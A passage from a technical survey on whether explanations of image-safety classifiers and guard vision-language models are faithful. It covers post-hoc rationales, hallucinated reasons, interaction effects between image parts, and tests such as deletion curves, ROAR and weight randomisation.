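Some newer systems let the VLM choose when to zoom. The log of its crops could serve as an explanation, but only if the crops are small enough to be informative. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, DyFo, on three sets of memes. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DyFo used an image tool on 21% to 28% of the memes, and only 12% to 15% of the memes had a crop that covered less than 85% of the picture. With the newer Qwen3-VL-32B, 28% to 41% had crops that small.

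### Reasons written after the verdict

*LlavaGuard* writes its rationale after the rating and the category, so the rationale can't have influenced the rating.

The training data follow the same order. People chose the rating and category for each picture. The developers then gave a VLM those fields and had it write the rationale, because a VLM that saw only the picture and the policy often wrote rationales that were incoherent or didn't follow the policy. If the policy made an exception for a kind of content, the rationale was a short description of the picture followed by a standard statement that the policy allows that content. LlavaGuard therefore learned to write justifications that fit a given verdict. If it rates the cook's photograph unsafe, it will probably then describe something that sounds unsafe, whether or not that led to the rating.

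People agreed with 81% of LlavaGuard's rationales and 88% of its ratings. That is a good result for plausibility, but a person who agrees with a rationale can't tell what the rating depended on.

SafeVision also gives its verdict first, followed by a reason of fewer than 30 words. In one sample output, the reason for a "sexual" label mentions visible breasts and "a black heart-shaped tattoo". The tattoo is irrelevant to the rule, and a reviewer can't tell from the reason whether it affected the verdict. In the last stage of training, Xu and colleagues gave the words of the verdict more weight than those of the explanation. GPT-4o rated the explanations 8.99 out of 10 for precision, conciseness and consistency with the image, none of which concerns what caused the verdict.

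SafeVision is about as accurate when it gives only a label as when it also gives an explanation. On a set of weapon images, its accuracy was 96.8% without explanations and 98.9% with them, and on a set of cigarette images it was 97.0% both times. Explanations increase the time per image from 0.065 to 0.313 seconds. For categories that weren't in the training data, however, the prompt lists a description of the image and a reason before the result, so the reason could affect the verdict. Interpreting SafeVision's reasons therefore requires knowing which prompt produced them.

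A reason that comes after the verdict may still be accurate, because the model draws on the same visual tokens for both. One check that takes little compute is to replace the verdict with its opposite and let the model continue. If the model justifies "safe" as confidently as it justified "unsafe", its reasons are weak evidence of how it reached either verdict.

### False reasons and real causes

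Reasons that a model writes before its verdict are often wrong about the picture. Wang and colleagues split the reasons for verdicts on memes into single visual claims and had a model check each one against the image. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, the picture did not support 19% to 27% of its claims, depending on the dataset. The 32B version was no better. Mistakes were more common about attributes and relations, such as what someone is doing to whom, than about whether an object was present. Even when every visual claim was right, a model sometimes correctly labelled a meme as harmful but named the wrong target.

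Bao and colleagues asked vision-language models whether protest photographs broke a rule against violence. Among photographs with a violence score of at most 0.1, DeepSeek-VL labelled 81.6% as violent, MiniCPM-V 57.6% and LLaVA 45.6%. The models' written explanations were that protests are easily associated with conflict, so violence was implied, though nothing in the pictures supported this.

A model's written reason can be false about the image and still explain the decision accurately. Suppose a guard model flags a photo of a cook in a sauce-stained apron and writes that the apron is covered in blood. The statement is wrong, but mistaking sauce for blood may be what caused the flag, and a reviewer could use the statement to find the mistake at once. If the model also writes that the cook is holding a knife, that statement is true but might have had no influence on the verdict. Checking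 reasons against the image would reject the more useful statement, so it can't replace a test of what caused the verdict.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, developed an automated test of this kind. It treats the model's reason as a hypothesis. It extracts the visual concepts from the reason, removes them from the picture by inpainting, and repeats the question. It then scores whether the answer and the explanation change as they should. On 120 questions about everyday pictures, Ding and colleagues found substantial gaps between the reasons several VLMs gave and what their answers depended on. The questions were not about safety, but the same procedure would work for a guard model.

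For the cook's photograph, the edit would replace the stained apron with a clean one. If the verdict changes to "safe", the stain mattered. If it stays "unsafe" and the new reason is about the knife, the stain wasn't necessary for the flag, although it might have been enough without the knife. As with any inpainting test, someone has to check the edited picture.

This tests whether the stain influenced the verdict, but not whether the model's sentence about it did, because the red pixels could have led to the verdict directly. To test the sentence, one can leave the picture unchanged, replace "the apron is covered in blood" with "the apron is stained with tomato sauce" in the model's reasoning, and let the model continue to a verdict. If the model still answers "unsafe", the verdict didn't depend on the claim about blood.

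Indirect evidence suggests that verdicts often depend little on the details of the written reason. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one reward for supported facts and another for using image tools only when this made the reasons more accurate. The share of supported facts rose to between 94.5% and 97.8%, 17 to 23 percentage points higher than for Thyme, another system trained to use such tools. Yet the two systems' verdict accuracy differed by at most about two points on each dataset. Some of the improvement in supported facts may come from learning to satisfy the checker, since the reward used the same kind of fact check as the test. But if the verdicts had depended heavily on the false facts, removing most of them should have changed the accuracy more.

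## Flags that depend on a combination of things

Heat maps, boxes and masks all treat the parts of an image separately, which suits flags with a single cause. If a flag depends on how two things combine, these methods can mislead even when they work as intended.

Suppose a photograph shows a person leaning over white powder, and a classifier flags it as drug use. The powder alone could be flour, and the person alone isn't suspicious. A second photograph shows two guns, either of which would be enough for a flag. The table gives invented scores for both photographs with their parts visible or hidden. The threshold for a flag is 0.5.

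| What is visible | Person and powder | Two guns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the person, or only the left gun | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Only the powder, or only the right gun | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Both parts | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Real filters often miss images that combine two harmless things into something harmful, such as a syringe and white powder. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated such images for *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* and found that LlavaGuard caught 47% of them and Q16 caught 53%.

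Hiding one region at a time gives odd results for both photographs. In the first, hiding the person lowers the score by 0.70 and hiding the powder lowers it by 0.85. These drops add up to 1.55, but the person and powder together raised the score by only 0.85. The sum is larger because it counts their joint effect twice. In the second, hiding either gun lowers the score by only 0.02, so the guns would hardly show up on the map, and a developer might look for a shortcut feature in the tabletop.

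The first pattern is an AND interaction. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) gives the example of a dog's nose, tongue and cheek, which together form a snout and raise the score for "dog". Masking any one of them removes the whole effect. The second pattern is an OR interaction. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) gives the example of a film review that contains both "boring" and "disappointing", either of which is enough to make the review negative.

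### Shapley values and the interaction term

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group earns among its members. Here the members are the parts of the picture, and the earnings are the rise in the score. One reveals the parts one by one, records how much each raises the score when it appears, and averages over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are visible, and there are $n$ parts in the set $N$, the value of part $i$ is

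$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Two parts can be revealed in only two orders. The person adds nothing when revealed first and 0.70 when revealed after the powder, for an average of 0.35. The powder adds 0.15 when first and 0.85 when second, for an average of 0.50. Each gun adds 0.85 when first and 0.02 when second, for an average of 0.435. The averages now add up to the total rise, 0.85 for the first photograph and 0.87 for the second, and both guns appear on the map.

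The map still doesn't show how the parts work together. For that one needs the interaction term, which compares the effect of both parts with the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is $0.90 - 0.05 - 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70$ for the person and the powder, and $0.92 - 0.90 - 0.90 + 0.05 = -0.83$ for the guns. The second value is negative because the second gun adds almost nothing once the first is visible, not because a gun counts against the flag.

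With two parts, a part's Shapley value is its effect on its own plus half of the interaction term. The person's value of 0.35 comes entirely from the interaction. Each gun's value of 0.435 is its effect on its own, 0.85, plus half of the interaction term, −0.83. A heat map shows only these totals, so very different classifiers can produce the same map. All three classifiers below score the gun photograph at 0.92 with both guns and 0.05 with neither, and all three give each gun a Shapley value of 0.435.

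| How the classifier uses the guns | Score with one gun | Interaction term | Flag after removing one gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.90 | −0.83 | Stays |
| Their effects add up | 0.485 | 0 | Goes |
| Both are needed | 0.05 | 0.87 | Goes |

The map doesn't show whether cropping out one gun would make the photograph pass. Integrated Gradients has the same limitation. It gave the red and the blade 0.5 each in the saturation example, where either was enough for a flag, and it would have given them the same scores if both had been necessary.

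### Pictures with words

A guard model often has to judge a picture together with a caption, a request or the text printed on a meme, and the harm may come from the combination. Hateful memes were the hardest of the six image-safety test sets in *SingGuard* for every model compared, and no model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.87 on them.

In *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, an early attempt to explain such verdicts, Hee, Lee and Chong (2022) asked whether the picture or the text mattered more. They trained versions of two older vision-language models, VisualBERT and ViLBERT, on Facebook's hateful memes dataset. For each of 500 test memes, they calculated the gradients for every image region and every piece of text, normalised them and totalled them separately for image and text. The average total was 7.7 for the image and 3.0 for the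 text in VisualBERT, and 4.1 for the image and 3.2 for the text in ViLBERT.

They concluded that the image contributes more, but noted that this may be because the models always received 100 image regions, while the memes averaged about 14 words. Dividing VisualBERT's totals by these counts gives about 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word, which reverses the ranking. (The division is rough because the model splits some words into several tokens.) *Text or Image?* (2024), a later study of hateful memes, used Shapley values and matched the number of image patches to the length of the text, with 16 patches for 14 text tokens, for example. This makes the comparison fairer, but two totals still can't show an interaction. If neither the picture nor the text of a meme is hateful alone, the whole effect comes from their combination, and dividing it between them explains little about why the model flagged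 the meme.

Two of VisualBERT's false positives show why it matters whether a flag depends on the text alone or on the text and image together. One was a meme of a woman with a joke about ordering a dishwasher and getting a "sandwich maker" instead. The words "dishwasher" and "sandwich" contributed strongly to the verdict and had high attention weights for the region showing the woman. Hee and colleagues infer that the model had learned to treat these words together with a picture of a woman as hateful. The dataset labels the meme as not hateful, which is debatable, since the joke relies on a stereotype about women. The other meme said that goat meat is popular in Islamic countries. The word "Islamic" had little attention on any part of the picture, so they suspect the bias came from the text alone.

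Attention is weak evidence for either explanation. A better test would be to compare four scores, as in the powder example: those for the original meme, the same text on a picture without a woman, the same woman with other text, and a version with both replaced. If only the original scores high, the developer needs more harmless examples of the pair. If the text scores high on any picture, changing the pictures in the training set probably won't help.

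Models often misclassify such combinations even when they classify each part correctly. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, contains 8,187 pairs, each made up of a real photograph and a written query. Annotators rated the picture, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. One pair combines a photograph of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Models were more than 90% accurate when the picture or the text was clearly unsafe by itself, but only 20% to 55% accurate when both were safe and the pair was unsafe. Random guessing among the three labels would be right a third of the time.

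In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled both the picture and the text correctly when it judged them separately, so explaining either separate verdict would reveal nothing wrong. The verdicts on pairs also followed the text-only verdicts more closely than the image-only ones, so a heat map that covers only the picture could leave out the main cause of a flag. The newest of the 17 models, including GPT-5, date from 2025, so current models may do better.

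Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, looked for the point inside a model where it fails to combine the question with the picture. They made 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in a small region, covering a median of 2.65% of the image. In the pair for "Can I cross now?", the traffic light is green in one picture and red in the other. They asked three vision-language models (VLMs) whether each combination of question and picture was safe, and separately asked about the detail that differed, such as whether the light was red. The models judged 78 of the unsafe combinations safe, but in 61 of those cases they answered the question about the detail correctly.

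To trace the verdict, they copied the model's internal vectors from its run on the safe version into its run on the unsafe one, at one layer and one set of positions at a time, and measured how far the verdict moved towards "safe". In the early layers, copying the vectors for the edited region changed the verdict. In the middle layers, copying those for the text after the image changed it, and in the later layers, copying those for the final token did. When a model recognised a hazard but judged the combination safe, the information was lost between the image and the text after it. Increasing that text's attention to the visual tokens that pushed it most towards "unsafe" recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, while the best of four other methods recovered 18.

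A correct verdict on these pairs doesn't prove that the model combined the image and the request. One of the three models, Gemma-3, judged 23 of the 60 unsafe pictures unsafe even without a request, so the image alone was enough for those pictures.

### Methods that display the combination

FIxLIP displays interactions for CLIP and similar models. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, hide random sets of image patches and text tokens, record the similarity each time, and fit a formula with one term for each part and one for each pair. For a set of visible parts $M$, the formula is

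$$\hat{v}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

In the powder example the fit is exact, with a constant of 0.05 and terms of 0 for the person, 0.15 for the powder and 0.70 for the pair. A real picture has far more terms, since 196 patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues therefore often select the 72 parts with the largest individual values first, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This selection might fail on a photograph of ten guns, because each gun would matter only when the other nine were hidden and could have a very small individual value.

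The user can select one word and see a heat map of only that word's interactions. In one example, the strongest interaction was between "doll" in the caption and a patch of the picture containing the printed word "dollar". An ordinary heat map might have marked that patch without showing which word it matched.

Baniecki and colleagues joined four photographs into one picture and checked whether each method linked the name of each object to the right photograph. FIxLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on its settings, and Grad-ECLIP scored 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. Grad-ECLIP was unlikely to do well because it gives each part only one number, which can't show which word belongs to which photograph.

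FIxLIP can also convert its result into an ordinary heat map by adding a share $p$ of each interaction to the values of both parts, where $p$ is the probability that a part stays visible during sampling. With $p = 0.5$, this gives the values calculated above for the two photographs. For the same classifier, each gun's value would be 0.60 with $p = 0.3$ and 0.27 with $p = 0.7$. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the method to a medical model. FIxLIP should also suit CLIP-based safety filters, where the pairs of patches within a picture would matter most because the text is a fixed concept.

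*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates the interaction term for each pair of an image patch and a word, averaged over random selections of the other parts. The method needs only the model's score, so it can also work on closed models. With 49 patches and 128 random selections, it took 70 seconds per example on a laptop. When one model was asked the colour of a bottle's white top, it wrongly answered "orange", and the method showed strong positive interactions between the question and colourful objects lower in the refrigerator.

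These maps show positive interactions in red and negative ones in blue, and the colors are easy to misread. If a gun in the picture and the word "gun" in the caption are each enough for a flag, their interaction is blue even though both support the flag. The printed definition also halves the interaction term, while the formula for estimating it does not, so comparing values between tools requires checking which version each one uses. MultiSHAP pairs patches with words, not with other patches, so it wouldn't link the person to the powder.

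*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives to find pixels whose effects depend on each other, merges them into sets and gives each set a value. It then adds the sets into a single heat map, so the viewer can't see which regions belonged together. One requirement of the method is that the value of two separate sets together must be at least the sum of their individual values. The guns break this rule, because each raises the score by 0.85 alone and the two together raise it by only 0.87.

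Lists of regions may be easier to read than interaction values. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) searched 5,000 ImageNet pictures for the smallest sets of regions that kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the pictures had more than one such set, even though the sets could share at most one of the 49 grid cells. The gun photograph has two sets, one for each gun, while the other photograph has a single set containing both the person and the powder. Counterfactual regions are those that lift the flag when hidden. In the gun photograph, both guns must be hidden, while in the other, hiding either the person or the powder is enough. A reviewer who saw both lists could tell the two patterns apart.

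*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) still uses sufficient sets of this kind, with superpixels instead of a grid. But a set that is enough by itself may stop being enough when more of the picture is visible. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a small part of one picture was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from it changed the label to a young newt.

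Some combinations are easier to describe in words. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of harmless pictures that are harmful together, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. OpenAI's moderation model caught 16% of the harmful sets when the pictures were joined into one, and GPT-5.4 caught 76% when it received them separately. Lv and colleagues trained a guard model, MiShield, that caught 92%. Before giving its verdict, MiShield writes three sentences that name the important objects, describe how they are related and draw a conclusion. A reviewer can check the relationship it describes, but the verdict may depend on something else.

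In *Demystifying Hateful Content*, Hee and Lee (2025) use one model to write an interpretation of a meme's picture and text, and a separate classifier that takes both the meme and the interpretation as input. A developer can therefore test how the interpretation affects the classifier's output by replacing it, as with a guard model's written reasoning.

A written explanation can also supply facts that aren't in the picture. In *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, Hee, Chong and Lee (2023) had people write down why each of 3,228 memes was hateful. One meme combines a picture of Anne Frank with a joke about an oven and the smell of gas. A line connecting her face to the word "gas" would mark the right pair, but a reviewer who didn't recognise her would still not know why the meme is hateful.

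## Testing whether a highlighted region drove the decision

A heat map, box or list of regions is meant to show what a classifier relied on, but it can look plausible without being faithful. In the cook's photograph, hiding the sauce lowered the violence score far more than hiding the knife did. A map that is brightest on the sauce is therefore more faithful than one that is brightest on the knife, even though the knife seems the more likely reason for a violence flag.

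Judging maps by eye would therefore pick the wrong map here, and so would measuring their overlap with a region that a person had marked. There is no known correct map to compare them with either. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew which pixels mattered to the model wouldn't need to estimate their importance. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which measure different things.

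### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common tests are deletion and insertion, which Chen and colleagues used to compare their region search, EAGLE, with other methods. These tests remove or restore parts of the image, from brightest to dimmest on the map, and measure the classifier's score after each step.

Suppose the cook's photograph has three parts: the sauce, the knife and everything else. The table compares a map that ranks the sauce first with one that ranks the knife first. The area under the curve summarises each row, and a lower area is better for deletion but worse for insertion.

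| Test | Start | After 1 part | After 2 parts | After 3 parts | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, sauce first | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Deletion, knife first | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Insertion, sauce first | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Insertion, knife first | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

The faithful map scores better on both tests. These areas depend only on the order of the parts, so a map that gives the sauce 40% of the total heat does as well as one that gives it 70%. Yuan and colleagues also report a measure called MAS, which compares the heat that remains with the score that remains. On a scale where the intact photograph scores 1 and the empty one scores 0, the photograph without the sauce scores 0.29. A map with 70% of its heat on the sauce has 0.30 left, which closely matches that score, but a map with 40% on the sauce has 0.60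 left, and MAS penalizes the mismatch.

Yuan and colleagues sort a vision-language model's visual tokens into at most 20 groups, blur one group after another and measure the likelihood of the model's original response each time. They also replace each value on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far. If blurring the tomatoes made "unsafe" more likely, the curve would stay flat, so highlighting evidence against the flag does not improve a map's score.

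The main objection to this test, as to any test that removes parts of an image, is that the classifier may be reacting to whatever fills the removed area. One reply is to remove parts in random order with the same filling and check whether following the map's order does better. This only partly answers the objection, because one large hole may disturb a classifier differently than a hundred scattered ones.

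Another objection is that the test favours methods that work by removing parts of the image, such as EAGLE. This is fine if the user wants to know what happens when a region disappears. But a fairer test would replace the removed parts with a different filling from the one used in the search, such as inpainting if the search used black patches. A region that drove the flag should score well with both.

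When the score depends on a combination of regions, reporting only the deletion curve or only the insertion curve can make even a perfect map look bad. In the photograph with two guns, removing the first gun lowers the score only from 0.92 to 0.90, while restoring either gun to the empty scene raises it from 0.05 to 0.90, so the deletion curve looks poor and the insertion curve looks excellent. The person with the powder shows the reverse, because hiding either part lowers the score to 0.20 or less, but restoring only one part raises it to 0.20 at most.

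Comparisons are also unfair if one method keeps more of the input than another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a test for language models that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps three times as many words as one whose scores average 0.2, and it may preserve the output better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. No method's kept words then consistently preserved the output best. An image test that keeps every pixel with an attribution score above a fixed threshold would have the same flaw.

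### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues wanted to separate the loss of information from the strangeness of damaged pictures. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Make a heat map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training pictures.
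4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures, and repeat the process for other percentages.

The new network was trained on damaged pictures, so they are no longer unusual inputs for it. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels probably held information that the remaining ones lack.

Retraining had a large effect. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. The original network's accuracy evidently fell mostly because the altered pictures were unfamiliar, since the remaining 10% of the pixels still held enough information to classify most pictures correctly.

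Removing the parts of an image that a useful map highlights should lower accuracy more than removing random parts. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than random. Two methods that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Averaging the maps without squaring them gave worse results than using a single map.

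ROAR retrains the network after removing pixels, so it tests a different network from the one that made the decision. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That is reasonable, but the result is harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't fall, as they demonstrate with artificial data.

Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on data with 16 inputs, all containing the same random noise in different amounts. Four of the inputs also contained a weak signal that determined the label. They fitted a linear model and removed inputs in the order given by a deliberately bad ranking, which put the 12 inputs without the signal first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these 12 were removed. With retraining, it held until 75% of the inputs were gone and the four with the signal began to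 be removed. They count this as a success for ROAR because it exposed the bad ranking.

However, a linear model fitted to such data would normally use the 12 inputs to estimate the noise and subtract it. The original model therefore did depend on them, and the test without retraining detected this. The retrained model could cancel most of the noise using only the other four inputs. ROAR correctly identified where the information was, but not which inputs the original model used.

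A suppressor variable is an input that a model can use even though it has no statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many attribution methods that give such variables credit, along with a deletion test called pixel flipping. A safety classifier might, for example, compare an apron with the kitchen wall to correct for warm lighting. A map that highlighted the wall would be faithful to the classifier, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the classifier treats walls as evidence of violence.

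ROAR can also mislead when several regions hold the same information, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore test several percentages of pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and a later variant, ROAD, have a persistent bias linked to how blurry the maps are, so a good result may partly reflect a map's smoothness. The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. Few platforms would retrain a large guard model this way, and doing so would evaluate a method over a whole dataset without showing whether the map for one disputed photograph was right.

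### Randomising the model's weights

A heat map can look sensible without depending on what the classifier has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, and found that some were strikingly similar. In the cook's photograph, an edge detector would probably trace the outline of the blade, and a reviewer could easily mistake that outline for evidence that the classifier had reacted to a weapon.

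The main test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and makes a new map after each step. Random weights contain no information about violence, so a map that barely changes can't be showing what the original network had learned. A second test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a properly trained network.

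When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's layers, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the sharpened version of Grad-CAM, failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values in the maps. Suppose the method gives the sauce +0.6, the tomatoes −0.3 and the knife +0.1 for the trained network, and −0.6, +0.3 and −0.1 for a randomised one. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, but with the signs included it is −1. In the real test, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the outline of a bird stayed visible in the maps through several more layers. The outline persisted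 partly because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which carries shapes from the image into the map.

The main objection to this test is that its outcome depends on the pictures as well as the method. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps of that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these pictures. Their maps highlighted the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation's failure in the original test is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it first seemed.

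Weight randomisation takes little compute and is still in use. It can rule out a highlighting method, but a pass shows only that the map depends on the model's weights. Random noise generated from the weights would also pass, so the test can't show that the sauce caused the cook's flag. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image classifier called HiT, found that the maps changed greatly, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong to draw from a change in the maps.

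### Overlap with regions that people marked

Overlap is easy to calculate once someone has drawn the masks, and researchers often report it next to deletion scores. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) refined a method that reads a word's score directly from each visual token. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the changes raised a measure of overlap with object masks from 39.10 to 44.45 on captioned photographs and from 30.83 to 37.20 on a second dataset. Liang and colleagues describe overlap as a measure of plausibility, which is separate from how sensitive the model's output is to the region.

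A person asked to mark the weapon in the cook's photograph would outline the knife. The unfaithful map would overlap with this outline almost perfectly, and the faithful map wouldn't overlap with it at all. *GLIMPSE* (2025) similarly points out that comparing a VLM's map with human attention can unfairly penalise a map that follows the model's hallucination or finds a valid cue that people overlooked. The recall and precision that Hang and colleagues measured against annotated masks have this limitation too.

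Overlap can still be the right measure for a tool that blurs harmful content, where the cause of the verdict doesn't matter. It measures faithfulness only when someone knows in advance what the classifier relies on, for example because they planted a shortcut feature in its training data.

### How well methods do on vision-language models

Recent studies of VLMs mostly use deletion and insertion tests. Yuan and colleagues compared eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B in September 2026. The table shows the results for four of them on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, when only the visual tokens were blurred or restored.

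| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.665, 1st of 8 | 0.379, 1st of 8 |
| Attention rollout | 0.627, 2nd | 0.444, 6th |
| AttnLRP | 0.612, 4th | 0.419, 3rd |
| HETA | 0.564, 7th | 0.480, 7th |

Attention rollout ranks second-best when the test restores patches and third-worst when it removes them. The same difference appeared on a harder version of the benchmark, so it probably isn't specific to one dataset. One possible explanation is redundancy, as in the example with two guns. The top-ranked patches may be enough to restore the classifier's answer, while other patches can replace them when they are removed.

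Comparing methods with each other can also hide how weak some of the results are. If the likelihood fell in a straight line as the picture disappeared, the area under the curve would be 0.5. On MMStar, another benchmark in the study, HETA scored 0.497 for insertion and 0.463 for deletion. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, which wouldn't necessarily produce a straight line, so it is unclear how much better than chance these maps are.

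The most relevant result for wrong flags is that VTRACE's maps were less faithful, by the deletion test, when the model answered incorrectly. Its average deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.333 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. The best score among the other methods also got worse, from 0.377 to 0.424. Insertion scores hardly changed. VTRACE beat the other methods in both cases, as Yuan and colleagues emphasise. Wrong answers may depend less on any particular part of the picture, which would make them harder to explain with a map.

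Other studies report similar or smaller gains for their own methods. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tested maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 images from each of three datasets. On captioned photographs, its deletion score was 5.46% better than the runner-up's with 5% of the pixels removed, but only 2.57% better with 30% removed. In *GLIMPSE*, raw attention weights did poorly, with a deletion score of 0.904 at 5% removal and still 0.723 at 30%.

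Comparing such numbers across studies makes little sense. Yuan and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred picture, while *Saliency-R1* starts from a blank one, and the models and outputs differ too. When Imran and Lee explained which words in a caption led CLIP to match it with a picture, their insertion score was 0.256. That was the best score in their comparison, but it is far below the scores of every method in the table above. None of these studies measured faithfulness for a guard model's verdicts.

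### What the impossibility results rule out

Better benchmarks won't remove every difficulty, because some limits are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a broad class of models that includes neural networks, an attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Complete has the sense described earlier for Integrated Gradients. Linear means, roughly, that if a score is the sum of two functions, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods, meet both conditions.

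Suppose three classifiers score a picture only by how much red it contains. Each gives 0.1 to a picture with no red and 0.9 to one with as much red as the cook's photograph. A complete method must assign the whole 0.8 difference to the red in all three cases, because nothing else affects the score.

| Classifier | Score with half the red | Effect of halving the red |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.5 | Large drop |
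| Levels off early | 0.9 | No change |
| Peaks at half | 1.0 | Rise |

The cook might want to know whether a less vivid stain would have passed. The attribution doesn't show this, because it is 0.8 in every row. Completeness only requires the attributions to add up to the total change in the classifier's score from the baseline to the picture, and the score can vary in almost any way between the two.

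The theorem rules out a general guarantee that someone can infer the model's behaviour from these methods' attributions alone. Some of their maps could still be right, and the methods could still work on some networks. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete, but that doesn't show they do any better.

Repeated queries to the model can answer a precise question, such as whether the photograph would pass if the apron were clean. If a reviewer's tool inpaints 100 different clean aprons and 90 of the pictures pass, the estimated pass rate is 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This estimate holds only for the aprons this inpainter produces and doesn't cover other changes to the picture, but it answers the cook's question more directly than a heat map does.

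*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the classifier, stable when the classifier is retrained, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. The proof assistant Lean has checked a version of the proof. Suppose that blood in the training pictures is always both red and shiny. One classifier may learn to rely mainly on the colour and another, equally accurate, mainly on the shine. A ranking that puts the same feature first for both classifiers will be wrong about one of them. A developer can avoid this error by reporting the two features as tied, but the ranking is then no longer complete.

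*Signal or noise?* found this kind of variation in classifiers of heart recordings. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. The networks may have learned to rely on different parts of the recording, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the maps were unfaithful. It does mean that a map from last month's version of a safety classifier is poor evidence about why the current version flagged an image.

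### Testing a heat map with edited pairs

SafeEditBench, the set of unsafe pictures and edited safe copies mentioned at the start, could make these tests more realistic. Piao and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They took the unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set, in nine categories, and made the copies with Google's image editor Nano Banana. (Their description gives both 62 pairs and a total of 128 images, which would be 64 pairs.)

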